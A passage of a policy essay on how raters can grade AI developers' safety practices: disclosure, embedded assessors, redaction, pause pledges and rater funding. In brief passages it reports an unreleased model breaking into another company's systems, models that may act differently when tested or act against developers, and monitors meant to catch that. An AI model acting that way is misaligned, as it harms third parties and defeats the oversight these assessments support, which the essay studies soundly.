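Raters can use different methods and still produce grades that others can reproduce. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings because it would entrench an imperfect measure, make that measure easier for companies to manipulate and discourage attempts to improve it. Raters of AI developers have even more reason to keep experimenting, since nobody yet knows which practices best predict safety. But each rater should publish enough for an outsider to follow its method and see where a different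 judgement would change the result.

Alaga and colleagues recommend reporting the variance in graders' answers as well as the average, and would prefer more than 20 graders where possible. FLI had seven. FLI could publish the highest and lowest grade for each company in each domain without saying who gave them. It could also calculate Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement among several raters. The six ESG agencies' ratings had an alpha of 0.55. Researchers generally want at least 0.8 and treat 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions.

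Reviewers could also grade in two rounds, as in a Delphi study. They would first grade alone, then see one another's grades and reasons without names, discuss them and grade again. If the grades moved closer together, some of the disagreement probably came from evidence that one reviewer had missed. The grades might also converge because people deferred to the most prominent expert, so publishing the results of both rounds would help.

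Raters should publish the reasons for each grade. SaferAI does this best because it explains all 780 of its marks. A panel could not easily write that much, but it could name the two or three pieces of evidence that most affected each domain grade. Raters should also say which evidence they took from another scorecard.

Stelling and colleagues criticise developers for revising their frameworks without explaining what changed, because outsiders then cannot tell a sensible update from a weaker commitment. Raters should log their own changes for the same reason, since they change their indicators, weights and reviewers between editions. The clearest way to show the effect of a new method is to score one edition under both the old and new methods, as TPI did when it introduced its current version.

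SaferAI can easily recalculate its ratings without newly added criteria, because it marks every criterion separately. This would be harder for FLI, because its reviewers gave one grade for the whole of Current Harms, which gained two indicators in 2026. Google DeepMind's grade for Current Harms stayed at C while Meta's fell from D+ to D-, and nobody can now recalculate either grade without the new indicators. If reviewers had also given each indicator a rough mark, FLI could have shown how much of Meta's fall came from the change in method.

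## Getting information that companies do not publish

A rater may want to know how well a developer protects its model weights, the files that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the company's safeguards. The rater can read what the company has published, send it a questionnaire, look up what the law requires it to disclose, or use the findings of an assessor who has worked inside the company.

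### Public documents

A rater can check public documents to see whether a company's safety framework mentions weight security and whether the wording has changed since last year, but usually not whether the description is true. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) cannot score spending on weight security, so it looks at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. This is a poor substitute because a company can test its models thoroughly for hacking ability and still store their weights carelessly.

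FLI also finds it hard to tell a company with weak practices from one that has good practices but says little about them. Journalists and whistleblowers provide some of the missing information, though they probably focus most on the best-known companies.

An honest public document can still omit the information a rater most needs. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, with a fuller private version for outside reviewers. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

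METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, read the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A rater who had read only the public version would have had much less reason to suspect this.

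### Questionnaires

FLI emailed its survey to the nine companies on 20 April 2026, about six weeks before it stopped collecting evidence. It describes the survey as having 35 questions, although the contents page of the Index accounts for only 34:

- 16 on whistleblowing policies;
- nine on safety practices, frameworks and teams;
- six on outside safety testing before release;
- three on the company's internal use of its models.

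Questions 17 and 18, which FLI refined for this edition, cover each outside evaluator's relationship with the company, including financial ties, governance ties and commercial dependence. If a developer says three outside groups tested its latest model, but one belongs to a major investor and another earns most of its income from the developer, only the third is clearly independent. FLI can use the answers to record all three tests and judge their independence separately.

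A questionnaire can get facts that no company would think to publish, but FLI has no way to check the answers. It also publishes the answers in full, so a company cannot use the survey to explain in confidence how it secures its model weights. CDP is more flexible and keeps some companies' scores private. An AI rater could accept confidential answers on a few sensitive subjects, but readers would then have to trust that part of the grade.

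Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai responded in 2026, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. It was the first time since the first edition of the Index that xAI had not responded.

FLI can offer companies little for answering except a chance of a better grade. Investors and large customers back CDP's requests, so a company that ignores one may annoy a shareholder or an important buyer. Even so, many companies do not answer. The number of responses CDP received in 2025 was only about half the number of organisations its backers asked in 2026, though the comparison is rough because some companies respond without being asked.

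### Whether Anthropic's listing gives investors leverage

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company offered 980 million shares at $83 each, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The price rose 17% on the first day, valuing those shares at about $95 billion and the whole company at roughly $1.75 trillion, so the new shareholders bought only about 5% of it.

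One immediate benefit of the listing for raters is that listed American companies have to file regular reports and can face legal action if they mislead investors about something important. These reports cover matters that could affect the share price, such as lawsuits and major security breaches, but are less likely to mention a safety test that staff cut short.

Shareholders can also press a company to answer a questionnaire, but a stock market listing does not guarantee that it will. Meta and the parent companies of Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud have been publicly traded for years. Meta and Google DeepMind answered FLI's survey, but Alibaba Cloud did not. Anthropic and OpenAI, which were still private at the time, also answered.

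CDP's leverage comes from investors requesting information together. FLI could similarly ask pension funds to co-sign its survey, and Anthropic's listing gives the funds a direct interest in one more company. They might object to parts of the Index, such as the indicator on whether a company supports FLI's call to prohibit superintelligence for now. A separate factual questionnaire would be easier for the funds to support.

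Customers may have more influence than small shareholders. A bank choosing between two AI models can refuse to sign a contract until both developers have answered its questions. If many large customers used the same questionnaire, as those that work through CDP do, developers would also have fewer separate requests to answer.

### How to score silence

CDP now marks a company that does not respond, or provides too little information to score, as "Did not disclose". It used to give such companies an F, and had to explain that the F did not mean a failure in environmental stewardship. The new label is clearer because readers are less likely to mistake it for a judgement on the company's emissions or management.

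However, a company that answers CDP may still go unscored. CDP may decline to score a response that arrives after the deadline, and it scores responses in only five languages. An AI rater that covers companies in several countries should also distinguish refusals from late answers and answers it cannot read.

FLI grades companies that do not answer its survey on the public evidence, and it counts survey participation as one of ten Information Sharing indicators. The direct penalty for not answering is small. Information Sharing makes up a sixth of the overall score, so if reviewers weighted its indicators equally, participation would make up 1/60. Going from an F to an A+ on it would then raise the overall score by about 0.07 points (4.3 ÷ 60).

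That is far too little to explain xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 between the last two editions, but it could decide a close ranking. Z.ai answered and finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer.

Silence can lower a company's score more in Governance & Accountability. If the company has published nothing about whistleblowing and leaves those 16 questions unanswered, reviewers have little to reward. The lower score is reasonable, since employees cannot rely on a policy that nobody has seen. But readers cannot tell how much of the final grade reflects bad practices and how much reflects missing evidence.

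A completely neutral label would create a different problem, because companies with embarrassing answers would prefer it to a low grade. Economists have shown that readers can prevent this by being suspicious of silence. Suppose five companies deserve scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and readers assume that any silent company is average:

1. While all five are silent, readers assume each deserves a 3. The companies that deserve a 4 and a 5 gain by answering.
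2. The average of the remaining three is 2, so the company that deserves a 3 now gains by answering.
3. The average of the last two is 1.5, so the company that deserves a 2 answers as well. Only the worst company stays silent.

Surveying companies works only if readers notice which ones did not respond and can trust the answers of those that did. FLI's summary table has a row showing which companies returned the survey, but readers cannot yet trust the answers.

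When an AI developer does not answer a rater's questions, the fairest approach is probably to grade the public evidence and print "did not answer" beside the grade. A rater can do this research for nine well-known developers, though CDP could hardly do it for thousands of silent companies. The rater should also give no credit for practices that only the company could confirm, so that a company never scores higher by staying silent than by truthfully giving a bad answer.

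### Disclosure required by law

Laws reach companies that ignore questionnaires, although much of what they require goes only to officials.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | What companies must publish | What goes to regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model that summarises risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | Reports of critical safety incidents, and summaries of the risks from a company's internal use of its models |
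| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | A safety framework | Reports of safety incidents, within 72 hours of the company determining that one has occurred |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission since 2 August 2026 | A summary of training data and, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, summaries of the framework and model reports | The full framework, full model reports and reports of serious incidents |

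A company that does not sign the Code of Practice must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The Future of Life Institute also lists Illinois's SB 315 among the state laws that are in force or set to take effect.

SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a company that does so can now be fined. This makes it a little safer for raters such as FLI to rely on companies' official reports.

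The law also requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering. The company may leave out details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it generally has to describe what it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. FLI could score how specifically companies describe their protections, but it still couldn't tell whether the protections work.

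Most of these duties apply only to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Some of the companies FLI grades may fall below one of these thresholds, so a rater should not give a company extra credit merely because the law required it to publish more.

Incident reports will be of limited help to raters because California exempts them from its public records law. From 2027, the state's emergency services office must publish an anonymised yearly summary. Raters could use it to see whether incidents are becoming more common, but not which companies had them.

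A rater could ask companies for redacted copies of documents they have already sent to regulators. A company could hardly refuse on the grounds that writing a new report would cost too much.

### Access inside the company

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator whom a company gives access comparable to that of its staff, on agreed terms. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model is not enough. A model may cause serious trouble while the company uses it internally, long before release. Safety also depends on procedures that testing the model cannot reveal, such as whether the company monitors every internal use. And a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

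Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team has six members, and Anthropic supplied them with equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

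A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, each with its own task:

- **Apollo Research** has a team of six for four months. It will investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. It also plans another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.
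- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
- **Goodfire** will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publish some of its findings.

The terms differ in ways that matter to a rater:

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Employee-like access for assessing risks | Access for an agreed task. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides |
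| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information, and METR can say whether this affected its findings | OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information, and Apollo Research and Transluce can say how this affected their conclusions |
| Publication | METR can publish without an Anthropic veto | Assessors publish independently, but Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

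The restriction on internal models is the most serious, because outsiders know least about these models. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says it will give the complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but a rater will see only the findings about released models. Transluce also says that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access, so calling both arrangements "embedded" hides this difference.

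Under the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research cannot publish what it learned from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. The terms do allow Apollo Research to say that OpenAI refused to confirm something and to explain how that limited its conclusions.

OpenAI can also request delays before publication, though some delay is likely even when a developer cannot request one. METR's reviews of Anthropic's August report appeared on 20 October and 5 November, so a rater that stopped collecting evidence in September would have missed both.

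### The case for secrecy, and its cost

Companies have good reasons to keep some information private. A full account of how testers got past a safeguard would help attackers do the same, and a detailed description of how a company protects its model weights would help someone steal them. Anthropic says some relevant information is also commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training.

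A developer can have both commercial and safety reasons to withhold the same information. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying they contained information that could speed up other developers. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast may well agree with that decision. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider cannot tell which reason mattered more.

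METR could freely share its main conclusions with readers, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also said that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so a rater who has only the conclusions cannot judge whether METR interpreted it correctly.

On 27 November the chair of a House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". A private rater is unlikely to see evidence that a parliamentary committee cannot.

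A company's formal rights over a report are a poor guide to how much it will remove. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, but Anthropic redacted nothing. Their review relied only on the company's internal risk report. METR's later assessment used far more private data, which gave Anthropic more to remove. Deeper access can therefore make conclusions better informed but harder for outsiders to check.

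In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that private checking can work well yet. A financial auditor can check whether accounts follow established rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies seldom make claims about this that someone could clearly prove or disprove. If experts still disagree about what the evidence means, more of them need to see it.

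Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which assessors then try to verify or disprove in public reports. Specific claims would make an assessor's conclusion easier to interpret, but they would not replace the evidence, because a company could choose claims that are easy to verify and omit the most important ones.

An independent reviewer can at least check whether a company's redactions are justified. In a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR compared what Anthropic had removed with the reasons Anthropic gave publicly, and found the redactions justified on balance. Secrecy is easier to defend for methods of attack than for ordinary facts about management, such as whether staff completed the required tests before release. A rater could reasonably expect companies to publish these management facts.

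### How a rater could use assessors' reports

A rater without inside access can learn from an assessor who has it. The rater could give a company credit for the assessment, as CDP does for outside verification, if each report listed what the assessors examined, what the company refused to show them, and what the company removed. Transluce plans to document the conditions of its assessment using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and to list which of its access requests OpenAI declined.

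Comparing companies is the harder problem. METR's work at Anthropic measured how much AI speeds up research, while Transluce is examining OpenAI's safety tests, so a worrying result from one and a reassuring result from the other would be almost no help in judging which company is safer.

Raters could learn more from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the same exercise. METR assessed the risk that AI agents used inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

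That exercise still left out five of the nine companies FLI grades. Marking down the four participants for what METR found would penalize them for allowing the assessment, a problem that also arises when raters score a company's own tests for dangerous abilities. A rater could avoid this by scoring access and findings separately and giving no credit for either to a company that allowed no assessment. A participant with bad results would then score at least as well as a company that had kept assessors out.

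## Checking whether commitments are firm and kept

A company can answer every question a rater asks and still promise very little. A rater can use five tests to look for safety-washing, and most of them start with public documents:

| Test | What the rater compares | Are public documents enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | What the company promised and what it left itself free to do | Yes |
| Versions | The current text and earlier ones | Yes, if someone has kept the old versions |
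| Follow-through | The promise and what the company then did | For promises to publish something, yes. For work inside the company, usually not |
| Evidence | A safety claim and the test results behind it | Enough to find an unsupported claim, but not to confirm a sound one |
| Lobbying | The company's promises and its position on proposed laws | Mostly, though private meetings leave few traces |

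### Wording

SaferAI gives more credit to commitments worded with "will" than with "may consider", and the difference matters most when a promise would be expensive to keep. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. It is often unclear who makes the final decision. Developers also tend to promise to develop a safeguard without specifying what it will be.

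A company that says it "may consider pausing" keeps its word whether or not it pauses. For each promise, a rater can ask what would trigger it, what the company would then have to do, and who could waive it. If nothing the company did could break the promise, it deserves no credit as a commitment.

Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) automated a similar check in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives*. They used a language model called ClimateBERT to find climate commitments in 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020, all by companies in the MSCI World share index. They measured "cheap talk" as the share of a company's commitments that were imprecise. If a report contains seven commitments like "we are committed to a greener future" and three like "we will cut emissions by 40% by 2030", 70% of its commitments are cheap talk.

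Companies had less cheap talk when investor initiatives pressed them directly, but voluntary disclosure frameworks did not have this effect. Companies with more cheap talk also tended to have faster-growing emissions and more negative news coverage. *Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking* (2022), an earlier paper by the same team, examined companies that supported a well-known set of recommendations on reporting climate risks. It similarly found that their support was mostly cheap talk and that they reported mainly the less important information.

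These correlations do not show that vague wording leads to higher emissions, but they do suggest that wording is worth scoring. Raters of AI companies could do this by hand, because only about a dozen companies have published safety frameworks. Companies may learn to write precise promises about trivial matters, so raters should give most weight to the wording of the promises that would constrain a company most.

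A firm promise can also have an exception elsewhere in the document. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic wrote "we will pause training" if a new model became too capable for the company's existing security. But a footnote two pages later allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. A rater who scored only the main text would have overrated the promise.

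### Changes between versions

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, promises a delay in two situations:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
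- **All its competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every developer with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. It will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

"Highly capable" means roughly that a model could replace Anthropic's entire research staff, or that AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress. Neither promise applies if even one serious competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in cases the promises don't cover.

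Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change when it announced version 3.0. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and a company might be unable to meet the highest security requirements alone. Anthropic also argues in the policy that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

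Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called the industry's retreat from pause pledges a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Some people also felt misled. One participant in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online discussion of the change, recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious, but the company also had competitors in 2023, when it made the original promise and got credit for it. A rater should therefore mark the pledge as weaker and include the company's reasons beside the rating. Version 3 also introduced regular risk reports, with outside review in some circumstances. Raters should credit these separately so that they do not hide the loss of the original promise.

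OpenAI had changed its framework earlier, in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. Under the new version, it would consider releasing a "high" risk model with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical" risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the update as a sharper focus on specific risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them. A critic in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* agreed that the new structure was more sensible, but found that the framework did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked, and concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment".

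Google DeepMind's commitment to pausing was weaker to begin with. According to *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to*, a comparison of the 2025 frameworks, the company's response to inadequate safeguards "may involve pausing" deployment or development. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the April 2026 update an improvement overall but found that it still relied on the company's internal judgement. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless asked Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding on pause commitments", and could not tell which body inside the company could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

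Meta's 2025 framework required staff to stop developing a model that posed a critical risk. FLI includes Meta among the four companies that have since weakened or voided their pledges.

Comparing versions of a policy is hardest on the companies that once promised the most. A developer that never promised to pause could look more consistent than Anthropic because it has no such promise to withdraw. A rater can avoid this by scoring the current text first and reporting the change separately.

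Exceptions for competitors' conduct also affect one another. Suppose company A may relax its safeguards once a rival releases a similar model, and company B has to delay only if all its rivals are careful. If company C carelessly releases a dangerous model, A may relax its safeguards and B no longer has to delay. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry in this way. A rater can at least check whether a company must announce that it is using such an exception. Anthropic's old footnote required the company to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

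Raters should keep their own copies of every framework, because even a good change log can be uneven. Anthropic's log has five numbered points on the modest revision of July 2026 but covers the complete rewrite in February with two sentences, one of which links to an explanation elsewhere.

### Follow-through

Climate targets usually have a date, which makes them easier to check. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, studied 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. They found that 88 companies (9%) had missed their targets and that the targets of another 320 (31%) had disappeared, which leaves 633 companies (61%) in neither group.

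Finnair's 2020 target was one of those that disappeared. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), the airline did not mention it in its 2020 financial statements and had instead set new targets for 2025 and 2045.

The success rate depends on how a rater treats these missing targets. It is 88% (633 of 721 companies) if the rater leaves them out and 61% if the rater counts them as failures. The second rule is better for a scorecard because the first lets a company that expects to fail protect its score by saying nothing.

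Companies faced few consequences for missing their targets. The media covered only three of the 88 that failed. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports no significant change in the companies' share prices, media sentiment or environmental scores. Their media coverage and environmental scores had improved when they first announced the targets, so raters in effect gave them credit for the promise and did not withdraw it when they failed.

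The media were also more likely to report an outcome when the company disclosed it. An AI rater should therefore keep a calendar of promises and check each one when it falls due, whether or not the company mentions it.

AI frameworks contain few dates, but many promises fall due when a company releases a model. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report a model's safety tests, although its framework had implied there would be one. It published the card about six weeks later. A rater could mark this promise as "kept late", but customers had used the model in the meantime without seeing the test results. A large developer that did the same today could face a fine in California.

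The card also could not show that xAI had used the results to decide whether to release the model. FLI's 2026 Index found no procedure at xAI for deciding whether to release a model that crosses a danger threshold.

Companies sometimes report their own lapses. Anthropic (2026) lists several from the first year on its policy's update page. It finished one round of tests three days late, some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin in the policy. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk at most.

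Anthropic then extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. It said the shorter interval had led to rushed testing, which is plausible. But a rater who judged Anthropic's earlier conduct by the new policy would find fewer lapses, so raters should always use the policy in force at the time.

Anthropic now also publishes a "roadmap" of safety goals and says it will grade its own progress. By April 2026 it had achieved two of the goals. One was to launch some ambitious security research projects, which is easier than completing them. Anthropic has since replaced that goal with more detailed ones. A rater could track the same roadmap and give more credit for finished work than for launches.

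### Claims and evidence

A company may run every test it promised and still draw a conclusion the results do not support. In June 2025 AI Lab Watch published *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, which examined reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their models often did well on tests of dangerous knowledge, but the companies usually did not explain why the results still indicated safety. The problem was worst for biological and cyber threats.

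*New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* gives OpenAI's o3 model as an example. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, which implied that o3 could not yet do so. On one of the four biology tests OpenAI reported, o3 did so well that the test was becoming too easy to be useful. On the other three, it matched or beat human experts. OpenAI did not say what result would have led it to conclude that o3 could help novices create these threats.

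The same post criticises Anthropic for claiming that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The testers had probably not drawn out the model's full ability, so a low score was weak evidence that it lacked the skill.

A rater can check a safety claim in any model report by writing the claim in one sentence and listing the results the company cites for it. The rater then looks for a statement of what result would have led the company to the opposite conclusion, preferably one set before the test. If there is none, the rater should call the claim unsupported rather than false, because the company may have better evidence that it has not published.

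A checklist makes the reports easier to compare. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) scored how fully developers described their chemical and biological tests, using 23 criteria from a reporting standard called STREAM. OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test and eight of 22 for another. The report on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most five of 19 for any test, and the one on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at most 11 of 23. Together, the reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, so companies could improve their reports by copying one another, as SaferAI's peer ceiling showed for frameworks. But the checklist cannot replace an expert's reading, because a fully described test can still be poor.

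The evidence may also be ambiguous when the company is candid. Anthropic has said that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but that these tests alone do not prove the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were unclear. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

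Climate commitments are easier to check than AI safety commitments, because an outside firm can compare a factory's reported emissions with its fuel bills. A similar check on an AI developer would require an assessor with access to the complete test results and the model itself.

### Lobbying

A company can publish a strong safety framework while opposing laws that would require it or other companies to follow one. InfluenceMap, a think tank based in London, checks for this kind of opposition in climate policy. It collects evidence such as companies' replies to government consultations and executives' speeches, and scores each item from +2 for support to −2 for opposition. It also scores companies' trade associations, because a company can stay silent while its association lobbies on its behalf.

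FLI's 2026 Index found that reassuring public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It concluded that stated commitments were an unreliable guide to what these companies do.

But opposition to a single bill is weak evidence. In 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required large developers to write and follow safety plans, and argued that such rules should come from the federal government. A company might sincerely believe that, or it might prefer a federal law because Congress is unlikely to pass one. A rater could check whether the company has since supported a specific federal bill with similar requirements.

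InfluenceMap can compare companies' positions with what climate scientists say is necessary. AI has no benchmark as widely accepted, and FLI, which campaigns for particular policies, would be open to criticism if it used its own positions as the benchmark. A fairer benchmark is the company's own framework. If a developer promises outside audits but lobbies against a law requiring them, a rater can point out the conflict without taking a position on the law.

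Lobbying matters more now that some pledges depend on competitors. Anthropic has decided that it cannot follow all of its industry-wide recommendations on its own, and says it will promote them partly through policy advocacy. Its record with lawmakers is therefore part of the commitment, and raters should check it as they would check whether a promised test was run.

### One promise through all five tests

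OpenAI's 2025 framework promises a pause in development if a model reaches the "critical" level of risk, and events have tested that promise. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming Astra model had critical cyber capabilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). Another unreleased OpenAI model had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

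The promise would get a good mark for its wording, but not full marks. It is fairly firm, since it names a trigger and an action, but a rater would want to know whether "may be critical" is enough to trigger it and how much work has to stop. FLI's reviewers also objected that OpenAI's leaders can override its internal safety advisers.

The 2025 update to OpenAI's safety framework had already added the exception for models similar to a rival's. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework again, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It may have good reasons, since much of the text dates from 2023. Still, a company that rewrites a rule just as the rule starts to apply deserves close attention, and the rater should judge OpenAI's conduct in August by the old text.

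OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. Some Astra training and testing continued under stricter security, so on a strict reading OpenAI did not fully pause. On a looser reading, it did more than it had promised, because it acted before it was sure that Astra had reached the critical level. "Partly kept" would be a fair verdict, with both readings printed beside it.

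OpenAI said its new monitoring system aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. These figures describe the system's speed and computing use, but a rater needs to know how much bad behaviour it misses. OpenAI could measure this by planting some forbidden actions, then publish the share that its monitors caught. Outsiders also cannot confirm from public documents that the training stopped for two weeks, but an embedded assessor could check the company's computing records. OpenAI has since released Astra, so the assessor should also ask what evidence persuaded the company to release it.

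**Lobbying.** OpenAI has called for global institutions that could slow AI development when necessary, and FLI gives it credit for this. But the pause OpenAI endorsed in 2026 would take effect only if several leading companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. OpenAI did not define what would start or end such a pause. A rater would next check whether OpenAI supports any bill that would make a pause compulsory at the critical level, where its own framework already requires one.

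## Paying for ratings without losing independence

Checking companies' promises takes skilled staff, and someone has to pay them. CDP's main charity and its subsidiaries employed 516 people in March 2025 and spent £52.9 million that year. One person produced AI Lab Watch without funding. Funders can withdraw their money, so readers should know who funds a rater before they trust its grades.

### Four ways to pay a rater

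| Who pays | Whom the rater can afford to offend | Whom it can't easily offend | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rated companies (issuer-pays) | Campaigners, and any one company if thousands pay | The companies as a group, or one that pays a large share | Credit rating agencies |
| Users, such as investors | The rated companies | Investors who already own shares in those companies | TPI |
| Philanthropists | Companies and investors | Its largest donors | The Future of Life Institute (FLI) |
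| Government | Most individual companies | Ministers, and companies they regard as nationally important | The US road safety agency's crash-test stars |

The one real advantage of issuer-pays is that the rater can publish its grades for free. A rater funded by subscriptions has to reserve some of its work for subscribers. Donors can also pay for free publication, but they often have strong views about the subject and can lose interest in it. A government can provide steady money and compel companies to answer questions, but it may go easy on a domestic AI developer that it hopes will beat foreign rivals.

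The number of payers also makes issuer-pays much riskier for AI ratings than for climate ratings. A British company that chose CDP's higher fee in 2026 paid £5,985, about 0.01% of the main charity's latest annual income, so CDP can easily afford to lose it. If an AI rater split its costs equally among the nine developers FLI grades, one angry developer could cut its budget by 11% by refusing to pay.

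### Bond ratings and pollution audits

The bond market provides a good test of the issuer-pays model because Standard & Poor's (S&P) switched from charging investors to charging issuers in 1974, a few years after Moody's. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While S&P still charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's, but they rose to the same level once it charged issuers. The increase was concentrated among bonds that were likely to bring in larger fees or had lower credit quality, where S&P had most to gain from being generous.

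The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Gujarat required many industrial plants to have outside auditors measure their pollution. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the client.

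The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years. They took 473 plants, picked 233 of them at random for a new system, and left the others under the old one. The new system made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not shop around.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
3. Independent technicians went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements.
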